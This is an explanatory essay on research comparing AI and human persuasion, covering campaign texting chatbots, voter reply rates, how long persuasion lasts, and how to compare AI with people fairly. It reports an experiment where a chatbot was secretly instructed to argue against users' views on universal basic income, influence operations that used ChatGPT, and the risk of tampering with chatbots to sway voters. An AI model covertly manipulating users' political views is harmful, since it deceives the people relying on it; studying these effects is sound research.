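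The second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary ads of 30 to 60 seconds. AI was again no more persuasive than the ads, which did slightly better on the five-point scale.

Within a few months, chatbots went from tying with ads to beating them. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute this to better models, but the chatbots' instructions also changed. In the earlier experiments, the researchers told Claude to listen, build rapport and show compassion, an approach adapted from door-to-door canvassing. The later chatbots had no such instructions and wrote more than twice as much, 614 words compared with 281. Similar instructions made AI less persuasive in the 19-model study in *Science*, so dropping them may explain some of the improvement.

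### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first "receive" a message, by seeing it and paying attention to it, and can then "accept" or reject it. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

For a campaign, the two steps multiply:

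average shift across the list = share of people who engage × average shift among those who engage

Suppose that a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1.7% of them reply to its chatbot, and the chatbot shifts each of those 1,700 people by 5 points. The average shift across the list is

0.017 × 5 = 0.085 points

This calculation assumes that the opening text has no effect on people who ignore it. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the result from 0.085 points to only 0.17. An ad a quarter as persuasive, moving viewers by 1.25 points, would match the chatbot's original 0.085 if 6.8% of the list watched it.

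A human persuader's total effect also depends on how many people agree to talk. In the policy conversations, AI was a little under twice as persuasive as the professional canvassers, so a canvasser who got twice as many people to talk would have a larger total effect. But one person can hold only so many conversations, and an AI could make up for a low reply rate by contacting far more people.

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The published version puts the range at $48 to $75, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*. The researchers still concluded that chatbots didn't yet have much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, because it was much easier to expand an ad campaign than to find more people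 willing to chat.

A campaign can have a low cost per persuaded voter and still persuade few people. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people at 3 cents each, for a total of $3,000. If 1.7% reply and the chatbot persuades 13% of those who do, which is about the size of the effect in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, the campaign persuades 221 people at less than $14 each. This is far cheaper than the published estimate, partly because the example assumes that everyone who replies has a full conversation. But 221 is a small share of the 100,000 people texted, and texting the same list again is unlikely to persuade another 221.

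### How many voters answered AI texts

Several US campaigns tried AI texting in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". The campaign gives the chatbot approved material, and the chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day.

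| Campaign or company | Texts sent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign, cited by Tadepalli from the CBS News report | n/a | 1.7% of targeted voters replied |
| Vector Political, an AI texting firm | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8% to 1.2% of texts |
| Defend Our Courts, in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9% |

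The Vector Political figures come from a July NPR report, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). A partner at the firm, Marty Santalucia, also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. The firm's own totals seem to imply a lower rate, but both could be true if it texted each person several times. If 500,000 people received five texts each, 25,000 conversations would be 5% of the people and 1% of the texts. Some replies may also have been too short for the firm to count as conversations.

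At a 5% reply rate, the average shift in the earlier example would be 0.25 points, which is still small but three times as large as before. It therefore matters whether a campaign calculates its reply rate per text or per person.

The Wisconsin figures are for an election earlier in the year, and Wisconsin Public Radio got them from Defend Our Courts. The group texted voters it had identified as undecided, the people most likely to have questions. It told them the message came from "a virtual assistant", and about 99% didn't reply.

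A reply may be a single angry word. Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts with the chatbot. If 100,000 people were texted and 1.7% replied, only 170 to 340 would have conversations that long. The AI's large effects in experiments came from conversations with several turns, so assuming that every reply leads to a 5-point shift is optimistic.

*Powers of Persuasion*, a feature article in *Science* (August 2026), reports an even lower rate of interest. Only 73 of 8,000 people, or 0.9%, were willing to talk about politics with an AI, according to a commentary on the feature by the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没*, 2026). The significance of this rate depends on how the 8,000 were invited, since people are much more likely to ignore a link in an ad than a question from someone at the door.

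None of these figures shows that voters would rather talk to a person. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted by Javaid, said that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over only when someone replies. The low reply rates may therefore reflect what people think of political texts in general. One voter in Ohio told NPR that she gets up to five a day and finds them "super, super annoying". Jessica Alter, whose organization helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it. To find out whether AI lowers the reply rate, a campaign would need the rate for human texters working from the same list.

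The companies' figures also don't measure persuasion. No one compared the views of voters who were texted with those of a random group who weren't. Some campaigns weren't mainly trying to change minds. Parsi wanted people to feel "seen and listened to", and Santalucia emphasized how much information the chatbots gather about what voters want.

### How people feel about AI outreach

People may judge a campaign for using AI before they read its arguments. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a campaign that wanted to contact people about an issue they considered important. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would inform or persuade people, and whether it would use a human or an AI chatbot.

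In both countries, people judged the AI version more harshly on five of six measures. They found it less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought less of the organization behind it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". Open attempts to persuade drew a similar penalty, whether they came from AI or a person.

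The sixth measure, willingness to take part in the conversation, is the closest to the "receive" step, and it showed no consistent AI penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI outreach could damage a campaign's reputation, but it doesn't show that people would be less likely to reply. People are also not very good at predicting what they would do, so someone who says they'd be willing to discuss immigration with a chatbot may still delete its text.

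Once people are in a conversation, knowing that their partner is an AI doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues had Claude identify itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and the difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people were persuaded more when they believed they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI also argued back less. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change a machine's mind, so they put less effort into defending their own view.

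Exercise times are a much less sensitive subject than immigration, and participants had no reason to worry about who had sent the chatbot. The result is also the opposite of the one from the loan renewal calls, where AI callers lost most of their success when they disclosed that they were AI. A likely reason is that borrowers could hang up as soon as they heard the disclosure, while participants in a paid study had a reason to continue. If so, disclosure reduces an AI's success mainly by ending conversations early, which is a bigger problem for campaigns than for researchers.

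Campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose in the first message if a voter is texting with a virtual assistant, so voters there know before they decide whether to reply.

### What the midterm results can show

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, the November 2026 midterm elections should have shown signs of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli reasons that successful AI persuasion would have produced a late swing toward the side using it, which polls would have partly missed. Instead, the Republicans lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

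This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because the $187 million paid for ads. A person may have written the script for an AI-generated video, and the video can't respond to a viewer any better than an ordinary ad can. In experiments, the chatbots' advantage over ads came from conversations. Voters may also have distrusted the videos. In research by a political consultants' association, voters became more distrustful of videos with an AI disclaimer, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

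The polls are also a poor test. Polling errors, such as missing certain kinds of voters or misjudging who will turn out, could hide a small swing. And if a campaign persuaded people in September, October's polls would already have included that support, so its result in November wouldn't have been higher than the polls predicted.

The effect of even a successful chatbot campaign would have been too small to notice. Suppose a party texted every voter in a state, 1.7% replied, and 13% of those who replied switched to its side. About 0.22% of voters would have switched. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between the parties would change by about 0.44 points, which no one could detect within a polling error of four points.

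The Republicans' defeat doesn't show whether the ads worked either. The Republicans might have lost by more without them, and a party that expects to lose has more reason to try something new. Only a comparison with similar voters who didn't see the ads could show that.

Tadepalli has better evidence from foreign influence operations. In 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. These operations show that producing plenty of political text doesn't guarantee an audience, but they don't test the abilities found in the expert experiments, because they used older models and mostly posted comments rather than holding long conversations.

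Tadepalli also suggests that people who join experiments may not hold their beliefs very strongly, which would make them easier to persuade. This may explain part of AI's success, but it can't explain all of it. People likely to vote for Trump moved toward Harris during a presidential election, though less than people moved on the psychedelics measure. AI's lead over human persuaders was also largest among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position.

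The midterm evidence therefore fits the claim that AI persuaded few voters in total. It also fits the finding that AI is very persuasive with the people it engages, because the two would both be true if it engaged hardly anyone.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon argues more generally that persuasiveness is "the 'easy' part" and that getting someone's attention is harder. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that the 19-model study's own researchers agree that the long, information-dense conversations in which AI is most persuasive may be the hardest to bring about in the real world.

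In that study, conversations with AI were about 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model. A chatbot that engaged 1.7% of voters would therefore have the same total effect as a written message read by about 2.5%. A campaign could easily reach more voters than that with a written message, because reading takes much less effort than having a conversation.

People already take political questions to chatbots without any campaign having to contact them, which is a good reply to Simon. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of about 650,000 such questions a week, from a study commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. That weekly figure is more than 20 times the number of conversations Vector Political reported for the first half of 2026.

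These people have completed the "receive" step by themselves, and because they chose the subject, they probably want an answer. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny raises the possibility that a chatbot could also steer people politically while they were asking about something else. That would reach many more people, but it would have to work without their noticing, perhaps over weeks of ordinary use.

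The number of questions is still modest. If all of them came from the United States, which has roughly 170 million registered voters, that would be about one question a week for every 260 voters. Many of the people asking may also already follow politics closely, and such people tend to be harder to persuade.

A bigger difference is who controls what the chatbot argues. A campaign can tell its own texting chatbot what to say, but it can't instruct ChatGPT or Claude when a voter opens one of them. It can only try to influence the material these systems draw on. The study reported by NOTUS recommended that campaigns publish clearer issue pages, and found that chatbots often cited YouTube clips of old interviews. The companies that build the chatbots have much more direct control, as would anyone who tampered with the systems. Chen, Kalla and Le consider such tampering one of the most serious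 risks, because it could influence voters who had come to the chatbot for advice and had no reason to expect it to try to persuade them.

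## Effects over weeks and months

A campaign that changes a voter's mind in a September conversation benefits only if the voter is still persuaded in November. Most experiments on AI persuasion measured opinions within minutes of the chat. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants to see how much of AI's effect, and of its lead over humans, remained.

### Up to ten months later

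Of the 4,055 people in the three opinion studies, 2,782 returned five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months) and rated the same policies again.

| | Right after the chat | Months later | 95% confidence interval (later effect) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 27% |

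AI's lead over the humans shrank by almost three-quarters, from 5.6 points right after the conversations to 1.5 points months later. Over the same period, AI went from 1.8 times as persuasive as the humans (12.9 divided by 7.3) to nearly five times as persuasive (1.9 divided by 0.4). The later ratio means very little, because the humans' remaining effect could easily be zero. The lead in points is more useful to a campaign, and 1.5 points out of 100 is small.

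The percentages in the last column don't show that AI's persuasion lasts longer either, because both effects may have faded at the same rate. If the humans had also kept 14% of their effect, they would have ended at about 1.0 point and AI's lead would have been about 0.8, which is inside the interval.

Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster than that of humans, because opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to be less lasting, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little time to scrutinize them. They saw no sign of faster fading, but the estimate for humans is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

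The researchers didn't preregister the follow-up, meaning they hadn't published a plan for it beforehand. That gave them more freedom to choose how to analyze the results, although they used the same statistical models as in the original studies.

Nearly a third of the participants didn't return, which could distort the results if AI had persuaded those who did return unusually well. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. The researchers also reweighted the remaining participants to account for dropout, and calculated how far uneven dropout could have changed the result. AI stayed ahead of humans in both checks, but because the checks concern that lead, they give less support to the 1.9-point effect itself.

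The fundraising result didn't last. About four and a half months after the request for Save the Children, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. AI's lead was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, compared with 14.7 points the first time. The charity keeps the first donation, so fading matters less here than it does for a vote, though it matters more if the charity wants regular donors.

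### How quickly persuasion fades

Much of the loss probably happens early. In the 19-model experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking to about 40% of its size each month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 14% in the later follow-up therefore suggests that what remains after the first few weeks fades much more slowly. The two results come from different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

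Feelings toward other people may fade faster than opinions on policy. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes, some of them with a bot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy. Discussing Republicans' views made people feel warmer toward Republicans, but only about 21% of the effect remained a week later.

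The best-known evidence of lasting change involves conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 believers, using evidence tailored to each person's theory. Belief fell by about 20% in relative terms, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. The effect was still present two months later.

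In 2026, the journal *Science* attached a warning to that paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and approximate size, but *Science* was still checking them when it issued the notice. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The basic finding therefore looks sound, though Nyhan's comment doesn't specifically mention the two-month effect.

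AI may also be better at creating lasting doubt than lasting conviction. In the experiment reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people either discussed issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4, which tried to strengthen or weaken their views, or talked about something nonpolitical. Attempts to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, by Sevi and Mekik, appears to describe the same experiment and reports an average drop in confidence of about 4 percentage points.

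One possible reason for the difference is that people who are already confident have little room to become more so. Someone can also become less confident in their position on immigration without changing it.

In at least one study, the effect had not faded at follow-up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger shift in moral judgments after two weeks (0.158 on the researchers' index) than immediately after the chat (0.087). But the score for the neutral chatbot also rose, so the difference between the two chatbots grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. With about 50 participants, that increase could easily be due to chance.

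### Persuaded, or just polite?

Lasting effects also make it less likely that participants were only trying to please the researchers. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of arguments for a higher pension age may raise their rating because they think the researchers want them to. A control group doesn't rule this out, because people who have chatted about something neutral can't tell which answer the researchers want.

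Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness or inattention. This argument is partly convincing, but they asked the same people the same questions again, so some participants may have remembered the study and tried to give consistent answers.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) used a disguised follow-up to reduce this risk. ChatGPT-4o first tried to move Americans toward keeping US support for Ukraine at its current level, the middle option. About a month later, 70% of the 811 participants answered the same question in what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new design and extra questions on other subjects. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were still closer to the middle than the control group.

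The control group had talked to a chatbot instructed to make them feel more confident in their existing views, so some of the gap may come from that group becoming more fixed in its opinions. But a wish to please Walter is unlikely to explain the gap, because it appeared in a survey that people had no reason to connect with the first one.

A lasting effect doesn't show how much of the immediate effect was real. AI's effect in the UK studies fell by 11 points. People may have forgotten some of what persuaded them, or since heard good arguments for the other side. Some of the drop may also have come from people who had agreed out of politeness without being persuaded. A follow-up can't separate these explanations.

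Participants' wish to please the researchers is less likely to explain AI's lead over humans than its effect relative to the control group. People who talked to humans answered the same questions and had the same reasons to please the researchers, so this should have raised ratings in both the AI and human groups. It would exaggerate AI's lead only if AI made the desired answer more obvious, which its much longer messages might have done.

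### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

People who use a chatbot every day give it many chances to influence them, so small effects could build up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid people to use it for ordinary tasks. After about four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

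- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It could bring up UBI only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation.
- The control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view on UBI.

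| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Approximate shift on a 0 to 100 scale | 1 | 12 |
| Change in the share taking the AI's side on a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The figures of 1 and 21 points come from treating answers about the monthly payment as votes in an imaginary referendum, so they aren't comparable with the 12.9 points in the UK studies, which measure movement along a scale. On a similar scale, the open conversation moved people by about 12 points.

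The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant, but they tested for movement in only one direction, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval just reaches zero.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or about two per person over eight weeks, and 40% of the group never encountered it, despite a change meant to make it come up more often. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all three groups.

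Some mentions were also too balanced to count as persuasion. Only 44% of the covert group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. Adjusting for the people who had no such conversation roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of clear arguments can't fully explain why the covert effect was smaller.

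The covert messages were also short. The sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets gives people much less to think about than a conversation devoted to UBI.

The covert effect had probably also faded by the time it was measured. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument about UBI days or weeks before. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the overall figure. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

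Velez and colleagues found no sign that more exposure produced a larger effect. People whose earlier chats suggested many chances to bring up universal basic income (UBI) later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats suggested few, but they were no more persuaded. However, this amounted to only about one extra conversation per person. If each conversation added the same small amount, the difference would have been too small for this experiment to detect.

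An earlier test on the same service suggests that covert persuasion works better when people do discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly presented either the benefits of social media or a balanced view. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant.

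Politeness may have widened the gap between the covert and open results. People in the open conversation answered the UBI questions immediately before and after it, and most could probably tell that it was meant to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" than the control group rated a chat about autumn. The covert chatbot was rated only 0.13 standard deviations higher than that chat. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that could have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but they canceled it because the covert effect was so small.

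A company could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might object. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, though they didn't send fewer messages during the experiment.

We can learn a lot from the experiment about the limits of covert persuasion by chatbot, but it had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether people would do it better. A fair human comparison might be a colleague who mentions UBI a couple of times in two months of conversations about other things, and that colleague might not change many minds either.

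### Repeated conversations with people and AI

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing repeated conversations next, because AI's advantage from a single conversation had become so small. If each conversation left a lasting 1.9 points and these simply added up, seven conversations would produce about as much as AI's original 12.9 points. But people may get bored with the same arguments, or stop trusting a persuader they have caught in a mistake, as seems to have happened to Claude during the quiz.

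Human persuaders might gain more than AI from a second or third conversation, since people often trust acquaintances more than strangers. An AI that remembers earlier chats might also build trust, and it can return every week at almost no cost. The experiments can't show which advantage is larger, because the opinion studies matched targets with strangers, usually for a single conversation on each issue.

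The debt-collection study comes closest to comparing AI and human persuasion over a series of conversations, because both AI and human callers phoned borrowers repeatedly. But its AI was scripted, so the results are weak evidence of how a modern chatbot would compare with a human in repeated political conversations.

Researchers rarely check how long human persuasion lasts, even after a single conversation. In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, human persuaders could earn $1 for changing their partner's opinion and could use the same list of arguments as the AI. The AI, the humans and a written version of the arguments were about equally effective at moving people toward the middle. The experiment had no follow-up, so the three could have had quite different effects a month later.

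## What a fair comparison requires

AI and human persuaders tied in Walter's experiment. AI clearly won some of the other comparisons, and people won a few. The main comparisons differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Experiment | Task and outcome | Audience | Human baseline | Medium | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues | Raise support for a claim (rating) | Paid participants | Online workers, bonus for the best | One written argument | No clear leader |
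| Salvi and colleagues | Win over a debate opponent (rating) | Paid participants | Other participants, flat pay | Timed text debate | AI, if it had a profile of the opponent |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Steer quiz answers (answers chosen) | Paid quiz takers | Other participants, small prizes | Text chat | AI |
| University of Zurich | Change a poster's view (deltas) | Reddit users who had asked for challenges | The forum's commenters | Public text replies | AI |
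| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Change a view on policy (rating) | Paid participants | Online workers, debaters, canvassers | Text chat | AI |
| The same, slowed-down AI | Change a view on policy (rating) | Paid participants | Coached elite debaters | Text chat | Tie |
| The same, donations | Raise money (share of a £1 bonus) | Paid participants | Professional canvassers | Text chat | AI |
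| Caffier and colleagues | Raise money (share of a 10-cent bonus) | Paid participants | Students, then the public | Single posts | AI, slightly |
| Walter | Moderate views on immigration (rating) | Study participants | People who could earn $1 | Conversation | Tie |
| Moore and colleagues, bot | Steer a choice of proposal | A rational bot | Online workers | Text chat | Humans if preferences were hidden, AI if shown |
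| The same, people | Steer a choice of proposal | Paid participants | Online workers | Text chat | AI, clearly only if preferences were shown |
| Zhu and colleagues, job offer | Negotiate terms (share of the surplus) | Business students | The same students | Text | No clear leader |
| Belluzzo and colleagues | Win a debate (raters' verdicts) | Raters | Experienced debaters | Text debate | Tie |
| Project Debater, 2019 | Win a debate (audience vote) | Live audience | A champion debater | Speech | Human |
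| Choi and colleagues | Collect overdue debts (share repaid) | Borrowers in arrears | Working debt collectors | Phone | Humans |
| Luo and colleagues, 2019 | Renew a loan (offers accepted) | Borrowers | Proficient callers | Phone | Tie, or humans if the AI identified itself |
| Tannenbaum | Sell on websites (purchases) | Shoppers who used the chat | Sales staff | Text chat | Tie |

### What AI's wins have in common

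Whenever AI clearly outperformed human persuaders, the persuasion took place in writing and the persuaders were strangers to their targets. The targets had agreed to take part or, on Reddit, had asked to have their views challenged. In most of these tasks, being able to supply more information was also an advantage.

AI doesn't always beat people under these conditions. The shoppers in Tannenbaum's study also chose to chat by text with strangers, and the AI only matched the human staff.

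The cases that people won differ from those AI won in several ways. The champion debater and the debt collectors spoke aloud, and the borrowers probably didn't want the call. The AI systems in all three spoken comparisons were also much simpler than today's language models. Since speech and older technology always appear together in the table, the results can't show which hurt AI more.

The loss to the rational bot has a different cause, because o3 is a fairly recent model and the game was played in text. The persuader had to find out what the bot wanted, and extra facts could ruin the result.

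### Better at arguing, or better as a replacement?

What makes a comparison fair depends on the question. To find out whether AI or a person argues better, researchers should give both the same time, message length, speed and tools, so that any remaining gap comes from how well each one argues. To find out what would happen if an organization used AI in place of a person, they should let each work as it normally would, so the AI can write 300 words in a second and the canvasser can talk to people on their doorsteps.

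In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) approaches the question of equal conditions by separating what a mind or machine knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). In experiments, for example, babies stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They know something about gravity, but poor control of their hands hides this when they drop their toys.

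Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone draws three methods from research on image recognition, and each has a counterpart in persuasion.

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make software mistake a cat for a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers made the software view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool it also fooled people who saw the picture briefly. Slowing down a persuasive AI follows the same logic.
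- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some software labels meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from a similar list of labels agreed with the software more often than chance would predict. A persuasion experiment could give people the AI's exact instructions and no time to research the topic.
- **Give each side a suitable version of the task.** Psychologists who compare how species learn from rewards might give water to rats and stickers to children. A persuasion researcher could randomly assign people to a visit from a canvasser or a text chat with an AI.

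Firestone asks whether machines think as people do, and mostly discusses cases where tests understate machines' ability. In persuasion, the test may understate people's ability instead. Firestone's closest example is video games, where AI players may have a complete view of the map and superhuman reaction times. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI benchmarks, because people and machines often take a test in different ways.

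Equal conditions make a test less like real life. Moore and colleagues dealt with this by running three experiments, each less controlled and more realistic than the last. The winner changed between experiments, so a researcher who had run only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

### Two readings of the slowed-down AI

The case for slowing down the AI is that typing speed has little to do with skill at arguing. A debater may think of a good reply in five seconds and need another minute to type it. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write at about the speed and length of a debater, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. On this reading, the AI and the debaters argued equally well, and the AI won without those limits because it could write more.

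The conditions still weren't quite equal. The slowed-down AI took 92 seconds per reply and the coached debaters took 110. The AI's conversations also averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. The AI wrote about 55 words per reply and the debaters about 60, so the AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters roughly 280, a difference of about a quarter. The debaters had advantages too, since they had chosen the topics and had about 16 hours of paid preparation over six weeks.

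A more serious objection is that knowing many relevant facts is part of being good at arguing. If so, a word limit hides some of the AI's ability, much as clumsy hands hide what a baby knows. The AI's lead of 4.1 points over the coached debaters can be split into two steps:

AI − humans = (AI − slowed AI) + (slowed AI − humans) ≈ 4.2 + 0.0

The same lead can also be split by speeding up the humans:

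AI − humans = (AI − faster humans) + (faster humans − humans)

Nobody has measured the terms in the second equation. A researcher could measure them by letting human debaters paste in paragraphs written beforehand. If that made the debaters about 4 points more persuasive, writing speed would explain the AI's lead. If it added only 1 point, the AI would seem to have better material or to choose it better.

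The argument for testing the AI at full speed is that a campaign replacing its staff with AI would have no reason to make it wait 92 seconds. An AI is also always available. In the expert study, targets assigned to a human were less likely to be matched with a partner, because a persuader had to be free. The researchers analyzed only the conversations that took place, which is right for measuring skill, but a charity would also care about the people it failed to talk to.

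If the AI can use its natural strengths, the people it might replace should be able to use theirs. The expert study let the AI write at full speed but put unusual limits on the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for the target's reply. The canvassers, who normally work by speaking, also had to write instead.

The expert study's main result therefore does not fully answer either question. It applies best to organizations whose staff already persuade strangers by live text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly limit their claim, saying that AI could replace professional persuaders "in text-based campaigns".

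### Counting what a replacement costs

The debt-collection study is closer to a test of replacing people with AI, because the company let AI and human callers work in their usual ways and measured the money collected. Choi and colleagues also subtracted the callers' salaries. AI was still less cost-effective than people, except on small debts, where the two were about equal. This calculation leaves out the costs of recruiting and training people and of developing the AI.

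They also found that a better AI doesn't always bring in more money overall. The lender's largest AI upgrade raised collections by 3 percentage points over the first five days. But the human callers who took over on day 6 collected 3 points less, because the AI had left them with harder cases. In a trial that stopped on day 5, the upgrade would have appeared to bring in extra money that the human callers would have collected anyway.

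The Save the Children experiment measured how persuasive the AI and the canvassers were, but it can't show which would raise more money after costs. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute chat with a canvasser cost about £23 in wages and raised about 7p more than a neutral chat, and no charity could work that way.

### Choosing the people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people and AI systems work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. It also recommends testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample is a sensible baseline for the claim that AI is "human-level", but it is too easy a test for a claim of superhuman persuasion, which requires comparison with the best people available.

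*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that claims about human-level AI depend on the test and on which people took it. The paper cites a 2025 review in which Wei and colleagues found the same problems throughout AI research: samples of people that were small or chosen for convenience, different test items for people and machines, and results with no estimate of uncertainty.

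Persuasion research has some of these problems too. Schoenegger and colleagues tested DeepSeek on a partly different quiz from the one they gave their human persuaders. The expert study is better because everyone argued for the same ten positions and the paper gives an interval for each main result.

Good reporting would make such problems easier to spot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people they tested, their qualifications, and how they recruited and paid them. It also asks them to report the time allowed and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test. OpenAI's persuasion test on Reddit arguments would not meet this standard because OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the human replies.

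Hackenburg and colleagues report nearly all of this and have published their data, so outsiders can recalculate the results. But outsiders can't read most of what the persuaders wrote, because the team released only 24 example conversations. It withheld the rest because the transcripts often contain personal information and could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

### Pay and practice

The five groups of human persuaders in the expert study differed in pay, practice and selection. The canvassers earned the most per hour but had no practice in the chat format and no bonus for each conversation, while the debaters had both. To measure the effect of pay, a researcher would have to offer the bonus to a random half of one group.

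Practice helps most when people find out what worked, and in persuasion that takes a very large number of conversations. Suppose that a debater wants to know which of two tactics is better, that the true difference is 3 points, and that targets' changes of view have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier for the debaters. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the debater needs

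2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 3² ≈ 700 conversations with each tactic

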